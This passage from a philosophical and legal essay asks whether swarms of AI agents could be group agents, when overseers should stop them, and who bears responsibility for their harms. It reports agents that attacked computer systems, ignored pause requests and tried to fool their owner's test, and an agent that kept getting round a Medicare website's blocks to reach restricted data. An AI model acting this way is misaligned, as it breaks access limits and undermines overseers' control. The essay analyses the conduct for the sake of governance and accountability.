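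Even then, people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. With *h*<sub>0</sub> = 5, an expert who puts the chance of agency at 10% and another who puts it at 60% should both support the stop. They would need to resolve their disagreement only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of 5.3%.

The same figures give the value of an investigation. Suppose the group has a 20% chance of being an agent and stopping it causes a loss of 10. An overseer who could learn the truth first would stop the group if it is an agent and otherwise accept a harm of 5, for an average loss of 6. Certainty is therefore worth at most 4, and less if the group does damage during the investigation. If *h*<sub>0</sub> = 20, certainty is worth nothing, because the overseer would stop the group either way.

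### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the stop always works, but a group agent might resist it. Suppose that the stop prevents all the harm from an aggregate but only half the harm from an agent. With *h*<sub>0</sub> = 5, the threshold then rises from 5.3% to 11.1%. The stop becomes harder to justify because the group is harder to stop, which is a reason to look for a better stop before the run begins rather than to do nothing.

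A choice between stopping and doing nothing also leaves out milder measures, such as the log. In these numbers, a large harm to one person counts the same as small harms to many, and everyone has the same attitude to risk. The numbers also cover only one decision, but a stop that preserves evidence may make the next run safer.

The biggest difficulty is with *p*, the probability that the group is an agent. Someone who thinks groups are never literally agents would set *p* at zero, and so would never stop a group that was too harmless as an aggregate to justify intervening. Yet that person could still fear a swarm that replaces its coordinator and finds ways around obstacles. Also, if the remaining doubt is due to vagueness, there is no hidden fact for *p* to measure.

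Both problems become smaller if *p* is instead the probability of a feature that raises the expected harm, such as recovering within an hour of losing the coordinator. Followers of List and Spiegel could then accept the same value of *p*.

### Whom the precaution protects

Classifying a crab as a sentience candidate should lead to more care for it, but classifying a swarm as an agency candidate should lead to closer monitoring and perhaps a shutdown, because oversight of a collective mostly protects people from it.

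It is unclear what giving a swarm the benefit of the doubt means. For a crab, it means acting as though the animal can suffer. Assuming that a swarm is an agent helps protect the people it might attack, but works against the swarm's own interests, if it has any. An official who borrowed the phrase from animal policy without noticing this difference could protect the wrong party.

The reversal also makes the starting point less controversial. Regulators do not have to settle whether the people at risk matter morally, and those people can say which dangers worry them. Developers of any kind of swarm have a duty not to endanger people recklessly, as do builders of dams and chemical plants. Classification may affect how much a swarm's developer must do, but the duty applies even before the swarm is classified.

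### If the collective could also suffer

A swarm might be both dangerous and sentient, and overseers would need separate evidence for each. Birch warns that intelligence is not a marker of sentience. One of his examples is OpenWorm, a project to reproduce in software all 302 neurons of a nematode worm. In 2014 an early version was connected to a Lego robot, which stopped when something touched its "nose". A faithful copy of a mouse's brain might feel pain while being no cleverer than a mouse, and Birch would count it as a sentience candidate if it behaved like a mouse.

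He expects the opposite mistake with language models. People may credit them with feelings because they are good with words, and neglect systems with a better claim. The July agents' skill at breaking into computers is not evidence that they suffered.

Group agency also does not imply group feeling. List has used integrated information theory to argue, tentatively, that group agents are not conscious. On this theory, consciousness depends on how tightly the parts of a system affect one another, and it belongs only to the most tightly integrated level. The parts of one employee's brain are far more closely connected than the employees of a firm, so the employee is conscious and the firm is not. AI agents that communicate by posting messages are loosely connected too. But the theory is controversial, and it applies to physical hardware rather than software, so the argument may not carry over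 neatly to AI.

Even if List is right, the members might be sentient when the group is not. Birch classes large language models as investigation priorities, so a swarm of them could be an agency candidate whose members are each investigation priorities. Stopping a swarm of a thousand would then affect a thousand possible subjects, even if the group had no mind to harm.

Safety measures and welfare measures could conflict. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports an argument by Long, Sebo and Sims, and by Bradley and Saad, that practices recommended for safety would often be troubling if AI systems had interests. Many safety tests, for example, deceive the model about its situation. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes a similar argument by Moret, who identifies two main risks to AI welfare, overly restrictive limits on behaviour and reinforcement learning that conflicts with a system's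 own goals.

Not everyone thinks that AI safety and AI welfare conflict. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, reports the view that they are likely to conflict, but also the view that people should pursue AI welfare through safety, because humans will probably not accept the burdens of granting AI rights unless they benefit too. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that any welfare-like states in AI would affect its behaviour, so safety researchers should study them whatever their moral status.

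The threshold calculation can include the possibility of suffering. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the members are sentient, and that suspending them would do a harm of 50 if they are. This adds 1 to the expected harm of the stop and raises the threshold from 5.3% to 6.3%. If the stop deleted them permanently, and the harm of deletion were 1,000, the threshold would rise to 26%. These figures are invented, and people would disagree about how to compare such harms with stolen records. But they suggest that the kind of stop may matter more than the chance of sentience.

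Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reach a similar conclusion from American law. They distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores its weights and state for a later restart. They argue that even if future AI systems had a right to continued existence, the law would allow a compulsory off-switch, subject to regular safety reviews, because it already permits quarantine and pre-trial detention to protect the public. A pause should also do little harm in itself, since computers always pause briefly between the discrete steps of their work. Alexander and Simon do not propose rights for current models, and they note that governments can already dissolve corporations.

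Their argument concerns individual systems, and for a swarm it is less clear what to store. Copies of the model's weights are not enough, because each member also has its own memories and the group has shared notes and messages. When OpenAI's repairs wiped the message board in early July, the model survived but the record of what its agents had worked out together was lost. Saving everything would preserve evidence for investigators and protect any interests the members might have. It would also create a file that a thief could use to restart the swarm, so the file would need the same protection as the log.

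Suspension doesn't resolve the conflict over testing. An overseer may have to deceive a swarm to find out whether it replaces its coordinator. Rerunning the July configuration would mean giving thousands of agents tasks that no model had solved. If those agents were sentience candidates, the experiments would need a separate justification. Birch already proposes regulating experiments on emulated animals in much the same way as experiments on living ones.

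## Can precaution justify holding a collective responsible?

Precaution is harder to apply to responsibility than to sentience, because it is unclear whether holding an AI collective responsible is the cautious choice. Recognising that an animal may be sentient protects the animal and gives people duties towards it, whereas recognising that a collective may be responsible for what it has done would put blame on the collective and might take some off the people who built and ran it.

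### Which way does caution point?

When sentience is uncertain, it is usually clear which mistake would be worse. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 contracted an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord that left her unresponsive for around five months. Doctors gave her a feeding tube, but nobody explained it to her, because they presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she described the pain of the suction through her mouth and said she had wondered why she did not eat. Explaining the tube to a patient who felt nothing would have wasted a few minutes.

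Suppose a swarm causes $10 million of damage and a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the swarm, which owns nothing. The victims may then recover only $4 million from the developer, and if the court was wrong, its mistake has cost them $6 million. If the court wrongly assigns all the responsibility to the developer, the victims recover everything, but the developer pays for some harm it could not have prevented. A court would therefore blame the developer if it cared most about victims, but might blame the swarm if it cared most about careful developers. Blaming the swarm without reducing the developer's share would neither cost the victims anything nor help them.

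The chance that the swarm can suffer is no reason to blame it, because if it can suffer, punishing it by mistake would hurt an innocent party. List recommends erring on the side of inclusiveness only when deciding which entities might have rights and moral significance. He argues that before we assign responsibility to something, we must establish that it is the right sort of thing to bear it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes judging people for what they have done, as when we blame or punish them, from the responsibilities they have to carry out. Precaution concerns what people should do next, so it clearly bears on their duties. It is hard to see how it could show that a swarm deserves blame for something it has already done.

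### Fitness to be held responsible

List, adapting conditions from his work with Pettit, holds that an entity is fit to be held responsible for a morally significant choice if it has

- moral agency, meaning that it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements
- knowledge, meaning that it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it
- control over which option it takes.

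These conditions require more than group agency. A dog has goals and acts on them, but we don't think it can judge whether chasing sheep is wrong. Something also doesn't become responsible just because nobody else is. List points out that a hurricane isn't responsible for the enormous damage it does, even when people bear little responsibility for that damage.

He thinks some companies do meet the conditions. A company with a compliance department and an ethics committee can judge what it may do and act on that judgement, and outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get an answer. The July collective had little of this. Some members judged the attack unethical and left, so at least some of them had the information needed to make that judgement. But the group had no way to turn their judgement into a decision, and the attack continued. Its control was also poor, since agents ignored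 requests to pause.

A better-organised swarm, with a veto that everyone respects and a member whose job is to object, might come closer to meeting the conditions. Even then, a realistic possibility that it met them may not be enough for blame, because it must meet all three. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of being met, the chance that all three are met is only 34%. Each would need a chance of about 80% to make all three together more likely than not. The conditions are probably not independent, since a group that can reason about right and wrong is likely to be well organised in other ways, but the evidence would still have to be much better than the evidence that makes a collective an agency candidate.

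### What courts require

Courts require more than a realistic possibility before they hold anyone responsible. In a civil case in England or the United States, the claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that courts generally decline to quantify.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. For an overseer deciding whether to take precautions, the worse mistake is to do nothing, so the same ten-to-one ratio gives a threshold of only about 9%.

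Blackstone was worried about innocent people in prison, and a swarm that feels nothing cannot suffer from a wrongful conviction, so the most familiar reason for a high standard of proof does not apply to it. But a wrongful conviction can still deprive victims of compensation, and a developer that escapes blame has less reason to change how it runs its tests.

The law also deals with people whose capacity for responsibility is in doubt. In England and Wales, a child under ten cannot commit a crime, although some nine-year-olds surely know that stealing is wrong. The law doesn't hold such young children responsible just because they might know this, and instead expects adults to supervise them. It presumes that adults have the capacity for responsibility because nearly all of them do, but nobody has grounds for a similar presumption about swarms.

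### Negligence towards a possible group agent

The second principle of Birch's framework carries over best, because it faults the human decision-maker who ignores a sentience candidate. A counterpart for AI would make it reckless or negligent to run an agency candidate without considering what it might do as a group and which precautions would be proportionate to the danger.

A victim who sued under this duty would have to prove, to the ordinary civil standard, that the developer had ignored a realistic possibility that its swarm was an agent, but not that it was one. Emails, alerts and minutes of meetings can show what a company considered, but no document will settle whether its swarm was an agent. A victim who could show that the developer ignored obvious risks from agents sharing information would not need to mention group agency.

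A developer might answer that its system was unpredictable. List quotes Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines cannot in principle predict what those machines will do, and so cannot be held responsible for it. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses them, and he seems right. Courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm. A farmer who leaves a gate open cannot predict which car will hit the cow, but can foresee that a cow on the road may cause a crash. Since the reports on the July attack, every developer has had reason to know that supposedly isolated agents may find one another and cooperate.

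The duty also applies to companies that use other people's models. A hospital may choose how many agents to run and what they can reach, while the developer knows more about how the model behaves. Each could say that the other should have foreseen the problem. Where the harm is indivisible, some legal systems let the victim recover full damages from either and leave the two to divide the cost.

Negligence rules still don't cover a developer that took every reasonable precaution and did damage anyway. For systems that cannot be genuinely responsible, List suggests strict liability, which the food industry already faces. Owners or operators would pay for any harm, whether or not they were at fault, which would encourage them to build safer systems and buy insurance. The law already treats some animals this way. In England, the keeper of a dog that kills a farmer's sheep is generally liable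 without proof of carelessness or any judgment about what the dog intended. But strict liability may discourage useful work by small firms that cannot afford the insurance.

Vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, is less reliable here. A reviewer of List's paper suggested that this doctrine could cover an AI that behaves unreasonably while advancing its owner's purposes. But the July agents were trying to fool their owner's test, and a company would say that this was not part of their job.

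### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that in some groups of people and AI agents no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They imagine dividing the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, and propose four rules:

- **Attributability:** only participants who helped to cause the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
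- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant gets more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

One measure of an AI agent's autonomy multiplies how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's, with both expressed as fractions. An agent that scores 0.8 and 0.5 has a combined autonomy of 0.4.

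The proof concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents, such as a doctor who corrects a diagnostic model that then adjusts its advice. Let *Λ* be the lowest combined autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and let *n* be the number of participants in the smallest loop. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of that loop respond to one another, so under the attributability rule nobody outside it can have a share. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody inside it can foresee those outcomes with a probability above 1 − *Λ*. The shares can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *Λ*). They have to add up to 1, which is impossible when

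*Λ* > 1 − 1/*n*

This threshold, called the "accountability horizon", is two-thirds for a loop of three. In an invented trading firm, the lowest autonomy is 0.621, so the shares of responsibility can total up to 1.137, which is enough to assign all of it. If the lowest autonomy rises to 0.7, the maximum falls to 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone.

The result rests on three assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour must be a mixture of what a human-aligned policy would do and what the agent would do by itself, although the paper argues that an approximate mixture is enough. A participant must have some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if the participant helps to cause it. And the loops must settle instead of spiralling. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they say this tests only whether the model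 is consistent, and that nobody has yet measured these quantities in deployed systems.

Even when responsibility can be fully divided, the division may be a poor one. If the trading loop contains one person and two AI agents, the person's share cannot exceed 37.9%, so at least 62.1% falls on software that cannot pay. A developer that designed the agents but is outside the loop has no share in these outcomes. Because the foreseeability rule depends on what participants know at the time, someone who avoids learning about a risk can end up with a smaller share. Negligence law prevents this by using the standard of what a reasonable person would have found out.

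The theorem also doesn't apply to the collective that attacked Hugging Face, because its members communicated on a board with no human participants and the impossibility arises only when a loop includes a person. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that systems without such loops remain governable at any level of autonomy. This makes sense when officials review everything an AI drafts, as in one of their examples, but it offers little reassurance when nobody reviews anything. Their proof that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold is also weaker than their impossibility proof. It requires the participants' foresight to add up to at least 1, which the paper takes from a legal theory of causation instead of deriving it from the model.

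It is more useful to consider which rule to give up. Strict liability gives up the foreseeability rule, since the owner pays whether or not anyone could have foreseen the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest sharing responsibility among coalitions. They note that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the collective as a whole caused the outcome, which they think relational traditions such as Ubuntu ethics allow. Accepting this view would be a reason to recognise the group as responsible, but victims would still not know whom to sue.

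### Legal agents without moral agency

Perhaps the law could recognise the group without blaming it. Fourie separates moral agency, which involves an agent's inner motives, from legal agency, the capacity to create or change legal rights and duties by acting. Legal agency also requires more than legal personhood, since a newborn baby is a legal person and can have rights but cannot sign a contract. Fourie combines the moral and legal distinction with two others, between individuals and collectives and between humans and non-humans, and judges how settled each combination is.

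| Kind of agency | Example | Fourie's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | An adult who makes moral choices | Conventional |
| Legal, individual, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal, collective, non-human | A company | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation blamed for past crimes | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | A nation that owes reparations | Contested |
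| Moral, collective, non-human | A company blamed as a company | Contested |
| Legal, individual, non-human | An animal or an AI system | Controversial |
| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

Fourie discusses AI systems as individuals, and thinks the law might one day recognise some of them as legal agents when no particular human decision accounts for what they did. Their responsibility would be in addition to that of developers, owners and deployers.

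Companies are conventional legal agents because legislatures spent centuries writing rules about who may form one, who speaks for it and what happens to its debts. No such rules exist for swarms, even if counting as a group agent would seem to put them in the same category as companies, the least controversial one for a non-human. That classification would also have the odd result of making 700 AI agents easier to accept in law than one.

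### Could a swarm be treated like a company?

The best case for making a doubtful collective a legal person is that companies became legal persons without anyone settling what they are. Velasquez thinks companies have intentions only in an as-if sense, but they can still be sued. List points out that a university could not do its job if it could not own buildings, employ people and make contracts. Its rights exist because they are useful to people. He would grant AI legal personhood only if that similarly served those who matter in themselves, mainly human beings, and he suspects that systems with limited autonomy do not pass this test. A swarm with legal personhood could hold insurance, so its victims would have a defendant with money and would not need to find the engineer at fault. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a similar status, "electronic persons", for the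 most sophisticated robots.

Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers wanted this status to escape responsibility for their machines. In reply, List argues that making companies legal persons does not absolve their directors, and that the same would hold for AI. He is right about blame, but his argument is weaker on compensation. The owners of a limited company normally lose only what they have invested, so a developer could give each swarm a small insurance policy and leave the victims to share it. The developer would have to pay the premiums anyway, so strict liability with compulsory insurance would get the victims the same money without creating a new legal person.

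Punishment is also harder to transfer from companies to AI swarms. A fine changes how a company behaves because its managers and shareholders dislike losing money and will still be there next year, whereas the agents in a swarm may all have stopped running before a court takes up the case. List considers the possibility that a company responds to moral reasons only because its human members do, which would count against holding a group without human members responsible. He answers that the group only has to respond to those reasons, by whatever means. On that view, a future AI collective that could explain and correct its conduct might be held responsible, but the July swarm could not do this.

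Precaution adds little to this debate because legal personhood does not require agency. A shell company with no staff and no business is a legal person from the day it is registered, and no registrar checks whether it is a group agent. The case for making swarms legal persons likewise depends on whether personhood would be useful or would only shelter developers, and a realistic possibility that swarms are agents does not affect it.

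List's own proposal handles uncertainty better. Regulators would let an autonomous AI system operate in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible, or if its legal representatives are fit and accept full responsibility. Since nobody can currently show that a swarm is fit, a person or company would have to accept responsibility before it runs.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, and the agent was looking for information about health spending. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the site repeatedly blocked the agent, which kept looking until it found a way round. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' medical records.

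The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He promised that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately in future, and said it was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025 for other breaches. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, which would leave part of the burden with the victims.

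Fourie had observed that nobody attributed the actions in the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July to any particular agent, whether a company or a developer. In Sydney, the politicians readily decided whom to question. Albanese had described the AI agent as something that would not accept a refusal, and Kwon called the episode accidental, but the inquiry did not need to choose between these descriptions. Its members wanted to know why the company had taken so long to tell anyone.

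This is only a partial success for accountability. The case involved a single agent, so it doesn't show how an inquiry would handle a swarm. The immediate results were an apology and some promises. The government was considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

The government was also considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. Under the federal Criminal Code, the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The agent is not a person in law, and OpenAI says it did not intend what happened. This gap might lead someone to blame the machine. But the code also allows a court to find a company at fault if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Nothing public shows that OpenAI's culture did. If a prosecutor could prove it, the court could hold the organisation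 responsible as a group, much as List wanted for the ferry company, without deciding anything about the agent.
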